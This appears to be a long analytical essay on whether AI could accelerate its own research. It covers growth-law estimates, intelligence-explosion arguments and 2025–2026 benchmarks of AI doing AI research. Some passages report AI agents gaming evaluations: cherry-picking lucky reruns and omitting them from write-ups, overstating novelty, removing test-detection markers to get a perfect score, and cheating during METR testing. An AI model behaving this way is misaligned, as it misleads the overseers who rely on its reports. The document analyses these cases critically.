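The chess engine Stockfish has the most detailed record. Fishtest tests each proposed change by playing thousands of games between the old and new versions on volunteers' computers, and the developers keep the change if the new version does better. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024, and measured research effort by the number of tests per day.

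Improvements in the playing strength of Stockfish, a chess engine, can be converted into efficiency gains using its results at different speeds. A gain of 100 points in Elo, the rating scale for chess strength, is worth about as much to Stockfish as a computer twice as fast. Progress was mostly gradual, with one big jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

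A quick way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing effort by 23 per cent, which gives 2.4. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 by fitting the full growth law to the same data. The shortcut assumes that all progress comes from growth in effort, but a team that never grows also makes progress. For such a team, the shortcut would divide by zero and give an infinite *r*. It works only if effort has been growing steadily for long enough that the early years no longer matter.

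The fitted λ was 0.39, so doubling the number of tests sped up progress by about 31 per cent. This is the only one of Erdil and colleagues' cases with clear statistical evidence that effort affected progress. But effort here is largely computing, since a Fishtest test uses a lot of computer time and perhaps an hour of human thought. The result is therefore weak evidence of what more or better programmers would have achieved.

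### Estimates of *r* for software

Erdil and colleagues also made estimates for four other kinds of software. The table includes reinforcement learning because researchers had measured how much less practice its programs needed each year to reach the same score.

| Software | Period | Efficiency growth | Best estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
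| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The range for Stockfish is a rough conversion from its standard error of 0.15. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate relies on weak data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers, which nobody had measured, from the result that software had mattered at least as much as hardware and from the usual two-year doubling of chips.

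Every row except Stockfish also uses a single figure for progress over the whole period, so the researchers had to start by assuming a range of plausible values for *r*. They chose a very wide range, from about 0.03 to 38, and the data narrowed it considerably. But one figure isn't enough to test whether the growth law fits the field.

The count of researchers is just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published papers on each subject. For computer vision, they included only papers that also involved deep learning, a field that was tiny in 2012, and their figures imply that the number of researchers publishing such papers doubled about every 13 months. The total number of computer vision researchers would have grown more slowly, so using it would have produced a higher estimate of *r*.

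Later forecasts rely heavily on these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an *r* of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues, with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. It allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. If that range is centred on 0.32, *r* could be from 0.4 to 4.

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because it is the case closest to modern AI. They also mention an unpublished analysis by Epoch AI that suggested an *r* at least as high for language models. They then raise the estimate, because more efficient training is only one source of progress. Better tools around the model could perhaps double *r*, and new abilities that efficiency figures leave out could perhaps double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4. They also get about 4 for algorithms in general, by comparing a median improvement of 28 per cent a year with growth of about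 7 per cent a year in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates. Few of those people ever worked on algorithms, and Eth and Davidson rightly tell readers to treat the figure with great caution.

Ho and colleagues measured a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency, or about 2.6 doublings, which allows another rough check. If research effort doubled every year, the shortcut would give an *r* of 2.6, and if effort quadrupled, it would give 1.3. A laboratory's staff might grow at roughly the first rate and its computing for experiments at roughly the second. The shortcut's figure for Stockfish was almost three times too high, and the same overestimate here would mean that both values of *r* are really below 1.

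### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad uses the evidence on research productivity to argue against rapid self-improvement. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones left are deeper and more cautious. He cites Moore's law and medicine, where each billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

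AI researchers would face the same decline in productivity, he argues, because they would be searching the same set of possible discoveries. Research slows down partly because there is more and more existing knowledge to keep up with, and he grants that an AI would find this easier than people do. But the best discoveries would still be made first, and even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

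Thorstad is arguing partly against the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies, surely correctly, that one comparison from the start of computing, when all the easy ideas were still available, can't show that the proportion holds through many later rounds of improvement.

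Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, in chess and Go as well as in predicting weather, protein shapes and oil reserves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for the games, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A gain of 100 Elo points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by about 1.8. Doubling Stockfish's speed gains it about 100 Elo points, so that ratio grows almost in proportion to speed, even though Elo rises by only a constant amount with each doubling. Thorstad reasonably asks believers in an intelligence explosion to say which measure of intelligence they mean. The growth law avoids the need for such a measure by counting how many researchers of a fixed ability the chips can run.

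### Harder problems and faster progress

The main reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find. In the growth law, that only means that β is above zero. If AI does the research, however, more efficient software also supplies more researchers. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to efficiency, so that *R* can be replaced by *A*:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1. In that case, productivity per researcher keeps falling, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

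Moore's law can illustrate this if we imagine that denser chips had designed their own successors, with research effort doubling whenever density did. At an *r* of 5, each doubling of density would have needed 15 per cent more work than the one before but, with twice the workforce, would have taken only 57 per cent as long. Research productivity would have fallen just as it did in reality, while progress kept accelerating. At an *r* of 0.7, each doubling would have needed 2.7 times as much work as the last and taken 35 per cent longer.

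So the fall in research productivity can't settle the argument alone. Thorstad needs evidence that *r* is below 1 for AI software. The estimates don't provide it, but they aren't strong evidence that *r* is above 1 either. The most careful estimate, for Stockfish, is a little below 1, and most of the others have ranges that include 1.

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers also applies to anyone who relies on a high *r*, because an *r* measured over ten years may not last. In 1960 a study fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. For a long time, population had grown faster as it got larger, but then families became smaller. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of its hardware, but they expect the first AI that can do all AI research to be far below those limits. This is plausible, given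 that people learn from much less data than AI does, but *r* could fall below 1 long before software reached those limits.

### More researchers or better ones

All these histories come from fields that gained more human researchers of roughly the same ability. In the growth law, a better researcher is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but a larger group can't always match a more able person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. If a better AI researcher can find ideas that no number of ordinary ones would, the historical *r* is too low for a system that gets cleverer as well as cheaper to run.

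Thinking faster also differs from adding researchers, because twenty people can duplicate work that one person thinking twenty times as fast would do only once. An AI that used its efficiency to think faster, instead of running more copies, might avoid most of the loss that λ represents, as long as it didn't have to wait for experiments.

Fields may also have recruited less able people as they expanded. If so, effective effort grew more slowly than headcount, and progress responded more strongly to effort than the estimates suggest. Copies of an AI are all equally able, so adding more of them would not lower average ability.

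Other omissions make the estimates too high. Researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra experiments this allowed. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would not have that help. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 for this reason, which puts even the optimistic case much closer to 1. Researchers also tend to move into fields that are already improving quickly, so their numbers rise partly because progress is fast. A simple comparison can't separate this from the effect of their work.

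Nobody can correct the historical figures for all of this, because people never became many times more able while everything else stayed the same. AI models do become that much more able every few months, so a laboratory could give an older and a newer model the same research problem, number of copies and computing budget, and measure how much more progress the newer one makes.

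## How AI systems compare with human researchers at AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models, released between 2023 and 2026, the same research problems and computing budget, and compared them with 24 human experts. The best model beat the experts, but the test covered only designing experiments and drawing lessons from them. AI research also involves choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and inventing methods, and a system can be better than people at one of these and much worse at another.

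Being fairly good at every step isn't enough to do research alone, because a failure at any step can spoil the result. *EXP-Bench*, a 2025 test, has 461 tasks based on 51 published AI papers. Agents scored 20 to 35 per cent on single aspects of an experiment, such as its design or its code, but completed only 0.5 per cent of experiments in full. If an agent has a 30 per cent chance of getting each of four independent steps right, it gets all four right 0.8 per cent of the time, which is close to the test result. At 90 per cent a step, it would succeed 66 per cent of the time, so the ability to do a whole project can arrive suddenly after years of steady progress on the parts.

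### Choosing questions

*TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure researchers' judgement, distinguishes choosing a question from designing experiments to answer it. AI systems still do little of the choosing. OpenAI sorted the work that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and August 2026 into six phases of research. Agents did more and more of the implementation and experiments but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

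Researchers may be keeping the interesting decisions for themselves, so OpenAI also asked them where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

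People tend to remember their own contributions best, so these answers may give Codex too little credit. Even so, they describe a change within two months in one of the most important parts of the work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes one pretraining researcher who still claimed to judge better than the AI which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

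Choosing good research questions is hard to test because experts disagree about which ones are good. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, then asked experienced safety researchers to rate them. At first, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Anthropic then let the raters discuss their scores and dropped those they were unsure of. It estimates that a human researcher would agree with 77 per cent of the 92 comparisons in the final benchmark. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with 60 per cent. With so few comparisons, that is barely distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark also measures only agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have taught them more.

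### Designing experiments

TasteVal avoids this difficulty by scoring what the experiments achieve. The participant, either a model or a person, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. The participant reads the report and proposes the next experiment, and this repeats until 40 hours of chip time are used up. Since the same agent writes everyone's code, participants gain nothing by being better programmers.

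Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems and kept them secret, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. In a similar problem that they published as an example, the task is to choose the best 500 million tokens for training a small model from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours on the relevant literature, and none could use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and their best attempt became the standard for that problem.

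The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach it

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, most of which was pay. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of a model's six attempts at each problem with the best human attempt, so Opus 5.5's multiplier relative to a typical expert is probably higher than 2.3.

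The results were not 2.3 times as good, because scores rise quickly at first and then flatten. A model slightly better than the expert can therefore reach the expert's final score in half the time. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

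The problems also came with a quick and reliable score for every attempt, which frontier research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5 lost the same share, it would be about level with the experts, who had the score. The experts might also have done worse without it, and four problems are too few to be sure that the drop is real.

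A model can partly make up for scarce computing by thinking longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while it waited for experimental results, it began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run early, and it searched the literature more widely. It needed about 28 per cent less chip time to reach the same score, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

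Wenbo's *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a comparison that Anthropic made using real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal for the next step was rated better than the human researcher's in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60 per cent. This fits the TasteVal results, but the proposals were rated before anyone had tried them.

### Writing code and running experiments

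For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work AI would take over first. They named engineering ahead of coming up with ideas, and they were right about the order. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that by May 2026 most of the people he met at leading laboratories wrote code entirely through AI systems (*Import AI 455*).

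OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well AI agents do research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The table adds figures from the same study reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in the Russian report. Its rows overlap because some are broad categories and others are particular jobs.

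| Work given to the agents | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

An agent that watches a training run looks for known signs of trouble, while code that serves a model has to work with a lot of other software and run fast on many chips. This difference may explain much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table, and suggests the agents do worst where a change depends on many other parts of the system.

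OpenAI didn't give the same tasks to human researchers, who also fail at some tasks, so the 46 per cent figure doesn't show how AI compares with people. The company also warns that its staff may have handed over different kinds of work in October than in March.

The success rate also doesn't directly measure how much time the agents save. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 79 per cent, the task takes 1.1 hours of human time on average. At 46 per cent it takes 2.1 hours, and at 25 per cent it takes 2.75, a saving of only 15 minutes. The saving also depends on spotting the failures. OpenAI's researchers complained that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting.

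METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. By contrast, OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

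Ramez Naam, who also made the complexity argument against rapid self-improvement, thinks this gap discredits the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real work inside OpenAI and Google is far messier than any test a computer can mark, and that the gap is growing. This is a good argument against treating 27 hours as the length of job that a laboratory can safely hand over to AI. But both figures can be correct, because AI now does about as well as a skilled person on well-specified tasks whose answers a program can check, and much of a laboratory's work isn't like that.

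Agents can also run a whole stage of a model's development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training settings, chose the chips and ran the post-training script. An OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. Sol used a method that people had already worked out.

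### Interpreting results

Because training results vary by chance, a researcher has to decide whether an improvement is real. Suppose a method scores 50 on average, and luck typically moves a single run up or down by 1 point. A researcher who runs it ten times and keeps the best result will get about 51.5, even though the method is no better.

In TasteVal, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with different random numbers. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a result. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result means anything. The models still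 reached good scores, perhaps because the tests had little noise. The weakness would matter more on a large training run that a laboratory can't afford to repeat.

Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments. This skill can save chip time, because a researcher doesn't need to run an experiment whose result they can predict well. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from their own test and asked models to forecast each score, given what had happened earlier in the run. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that forecast's error and the unavoidable error from random variation.

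Misleading results are also a problem for the people who test AI. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### Inventing methods

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model search the literature online and sort 540 of the models' final entries by novelty. An entry counted as "tuned" if it followed a known recipe, "composed" if it combined known parts, "modified" if it changed the structure of a known part, and "invented" if it contained a part that nobody had published. None of the 540 entries counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones.

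The experts didn't invent anything either, since 20 per cent of their entries were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. The AI's lack of inventions is therefore not clear evidence of a limit on what AI can do. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention, or the problems may not have needed one.

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The human-developed method they were compared with was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its method's much slower training,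 and 35 per cent without that adjustment. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

After both models noticed that they were making no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored well by chance. Both acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both presented their methods as newer than they were. A person would have to check everything such an agent reported, which would use up much of the time it saved.

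Two newer models had probably read about SDPO in training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial, unacknowledged copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. So these models had trouble making a known idea work, which was an obstacle in addition to a lack of ideas.

InnovationEval is a harder test than it appears, because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had already succeeded, and most human teams trying to invent a training method with 3,000 chip-hours would fail too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same assignment without knowing which would succeed. The test also covers only one invention so far. But it is good evidence that an agent in mid-2026 could not be relied on to invent such a method on request, or to admit that it had failed.

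In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but each paper's own authors graded the result and rejected it.

Someone who has spent months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own, and these graders knew that the work came from an AI. But they also understood the question better than almost any outside reviewer would. Two papers are a very small sample, though both results agree with what Owen and Bye found.

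AI can have new ideas. A Claude model produced the core of Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month that Epoch AI published its test. One difference between mathematics and AI research is that a program can check a proof quickly, while a new training method gets only a slow and noisy score. If that is the main reason AI systems do better at mathematics, they will invent better training methods once laboratories find faster ways to check them, or once the models account for noise more carefully. The models may also have had much more practice at mathematics than at AI research.

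### Agents that edit their own tools

In the examples so far, people set the problem and the agent worked on a system other than itself. The argument about shoddy patches applies to an AI that changes its own design. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a program, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of itself once it could prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are infeasible for nearly all practical programs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

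Their system starts with one simple coding agent, consisting of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a loop:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own failures on a coding benchmark and proposes a change to its own code.
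3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

Keeping the weaker agents matters because a change that does little at first can make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, the score on a set of tasks from SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent, about as good as the best openly published agents that people had designed. The agents had modified themselves to view part of a file instead of all of it, edit with a more precise tool, record what they had already tried, and make several attempts and choose the best.

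The Darwin Gödel Machine could change only the tools around its model. The weights, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed, so the agent could make better use of the model's ability but could not add to it. New weights brought a much larger improvement. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench, as Clark notes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine was limited to the same 2024 Claude model. In this case, changing the tools, which an AI could do easily, gave a useful but limited part of the possible gain.

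The agents also sometimes tampered with the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues asked for a version that would stop claiming to have run tests it had never run. They detected these false claims using special markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

### Agents that edit training code

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, an AI agent tries to improve a small language model's design and training code. A person writes a page of instructions. The agent then edits the single file that holds the code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures its prediction error on text the model hasn't seen. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old file and tries something else. It can change the model's layout, the learning rule or the batch size, but not the data or how the error is measured. At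 about twelve runs an hour, it can try around a hundred changes overnight.

Karpathy left an AI agent running for about two days on code that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept also improved a larger model and cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Several of the changes corrected Karpathy's oversights. For example, he had left a multiplier out of one part of the attention step and chosen poor values for some constants in the learning rule. This is the best direct evidence for the third premise, that an AI will see faults that its makers missed. Karpathy is an expert and had worked on the short, clean program for months. But correcting the oversights produced an improvement of only 11 per cent, far less than an order of magnitude.

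The loop stalled on anything more ambitious. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy as saying that the changes were real but not ground-breaking research, and that the agents seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas. The loop even kept a change of random seed, a gain from pure luck that good experimenters would rule out. It also keeps only changes that lower the error after five minutes, which works against large changes. A new architecture usually does worse until somebody has adjusted everything else to suit it, so the loop would discard it.

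Autoresearch also does not improve the agent that runs it. The agent improves the training code for a small model that can't do research, and the agent's own weights don't change. To turn this into self-improvement, a laboratory would have to make the same changes when training the agent's successor and test whether they still help in a model of that size.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by adding tools that its deliberately simple first version lacked, and autoresearch improved mostly by adjusting settings. Neither made its gains by clearing away legacy design. The most successful entries in TasteVal also usually combined known techniques. AI systems that do research today gain mainly by trying more of what the field already knows, and doing so more persistently than people do. This can give them an advantage over their makers even if the makers' work is good, but the advantage will shrink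 as the neglected combinations run out, unless the models also start to produce new ideas.

### One researcher, a laboratory and the field

The best AI systems are already better than a single researcher at some steps. They write code to a clear specification far faster, and TasteVal suggests that they are better at designing small experiments with a reliable score. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model or with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. All but one chose the newest model. A single good researcher is still better at choosing questions, judging whether a result is real, and taking an open-ended project to a result that other experts accept.

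Research staff surveyed at OpenAI valued their AI coding agents less than their human colleagues. The company asked 101 of them what they would hypothetically give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of the people on their team or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of the team's computing. The typical respondent would therefore rather lose the agents than half the team.

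METR tried to measure AI's effect on progress across a whole company. It spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results in November 2026. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI but stressed how uncertain that figure is, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

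If we round the speed-up to a factor of two and accept the 80 per cent, Anthropic would still have advanced at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help. Losing that help now would cut its speed by 40 per cent. No laboratory has published the opposite test, in which the AI carries on without the researchers, but removing them would almost certainly slow progress more. METR heard that AI mostly helps as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, summarised its conclusion in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

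In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed at a much larger effect, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, since people had answered with little thought, and a researcher who finishes each task sooner may still have to wait for the same experiments. The early trial in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower is another reason for doubt.

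METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. The index covers easily checked tasks, where AI has improved most, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors go faster, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. But Anthropic had no obvious wish to exaggerate. METR's review of the company's August risk report also found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

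OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Its models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal index from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's public index since late 2024. The two indices use different tests, so the 17 per cent difference is only weak evidence of faster progress. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays a day, 11 times as many as in May, but the index shows no sign of a matching jump in results.

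Nobody has shown that an AI can outdo the whole field of AI research, whose researchers can use the same public models but not the ones companies keep private. The systems behind Anthropic's speed-up include three that the company finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released when METR wrote its report. These three may have put Anthropic ahead of the field, but METR compared the company only with its own past.

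## Whether the gains come once or compound

METR estimates that AI has already made Anthropic's progress more than one and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be. This could be a one-time gain, or the first in a series in which each gain brings the next one sooner. Removing the waste left by shoddy patches can directly explain only a one-time gain, because the waste eventually runs out. Discoveries can keep adding gains for as long as researchers find new ideas.

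### A hundredfold gain in one year

Suppose a laboratory's researchers double the efficiency of its software every year, but have never noticed waste that makes it 100 times less efficient than it could be. An AI removes all of that waste in a year. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so the laboratory makes almost seven years of progress in one. After that, every further gain needs a new idea. If the AI finds new ideas no faster than people did, efficiency goes back to doubling once a year, and then grows more slowly as the problems get harder. The laboratory stays far ahead of where it would have been without the AI, but its lead stops growing.

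The laboratory can also use the computing it saves for research. If its software needs a hundredth of the computing, the same chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the AI. Suppose the AI can do all the research, but the copies duplicate work and wait for experiments. As a result, λ, which measures how much progress speeds up with effort, is only 0.3. A hundred times as many researchers then make progress four times as fast, and a doubling takes three months instead of a year. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 9 per cent longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing, but it stays faster than it was before the clean-up for about 15 doublings, which take about eight years.

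*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". AI may speed up one part of the work until that part can't be improved further, or until the other parts account for nearly all the cost. A laboratory could easily mistake a spurt for the start of an explosion. The paper predicts that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

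### Tomasik's equations

Tomasik expressed the usual argument for compounding in two equations, in which *I* is the intelligence of AI systems and *t* is time. While people build the AI, their ability stays the same, so intelligence rises by a constant amount *c* each year:

d*I*/d*t* = *c*

Once AI systems design their own successors, the yearly gain depends on how intelligent they are:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*

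Intelligence then grows exponentially. Tomasik set out the equations to question them, and one of his objections is that the constants matter. Suppose *I* starts at 100, people add 10 points a year, and an AI working alone improves itself by 5 per cent a year. The AI gains only about 5 points in its first year. It takes 14 years to match the human pace and about 25 to reach the level people would have reached without it.

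His argument that an equal is harder to improve than something far dumber also implies that *k* might be small. He compared AI to a company catching up with the market leader. The follower knows what to aim for and can take the leader's products apart, but a company already in front has nobody to copy.

The comparison fits training data quite well. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out, language models learned from text by people who knew more than they did, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that surpasses them. Reinforcement learning has partly solved this problem in mathematics and programming, but it is less clear how far it will work in subjects where checking is slow or expensive.

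More basically, Tomasik questioned why progress should be proportional to intelligence at all. He quotes Hanson's observation that computers made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design work got harder too. The growth law allows for this rising difficulty. It reduces to Tomasik's two equations if λ and β are both 1, which makes *r* equal to 1. His second equation is therefore the borderline case, in which progress continues at a steady percentage rate, whereas an explosion requires *r* above 1.

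### Bostrom's case

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaned towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Tomasik condenses the case into six arguments, four of which concern one-time gains. Finding a single missing insight might bring dramatic progress. An AI that learned to read well enough might suddenly absorb the whole internet. Reaching human level might greatly increase funding for hardware, and might also attract many more researchers.

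Tomasik replied that most of this would happen gradually and well before AI reached human level. He expected companies to use AI to read the internet as soon as it could do so half-competently, and to invest heavily in AI that was almost as intelligent as a human. He was largely right about both. Language models were trained on much of the internet years before they could do any research, and Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are already spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. He was less right about insights, because he knew of no single advance in AI that had brought an astronomical improvement, and the transformer has since proved to be worth a factor of 10 to 50 in large models.

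Bostrom also argued that one project could pull ahead of a world with more total research ability, because most of the world's effort would go into other things. This helps explain who might win a race, but not why progress would keep accelerating. The only argument that explains the acceleration is the remaining one, that at some point the AI would contribute more to its own improvement than its engineers, and growth would become exponential.

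Tomasik argued that the world economy and Moore's law also build on their own progress without causing runaway growth. He took the speed of digital minds more seriously, since an AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, and its owners could copy it. But he cited Hanson's view that faster minds would raise output once, not permanently raise its growth rate. He added that even one such jump could radically change the balance of power between people and machines.

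### Twenty doublings

When AI does all the research, the growth rate of efficiency varies as *A*^(λ−β), so each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the last one took:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1))

The table shows two laboratories whose first doubling takes 100 days. In both, λ is 0.3, Forethought's median figure after allowing for duplicated work and limited computing power.

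| Doubling | Total gain in efficiency | Time taken if *r* is 0.7 | Time taken if *r* is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 100 days | 100 days |
| 2nd | 4 times | 109 days | 97 days |
| 5th | 32 times | 143 days | 87 days |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 223 days | 73 days |
| 20th | About 1 million times | 544 days | 52 days |
| All 20 | | 14.5 years | 4 years |

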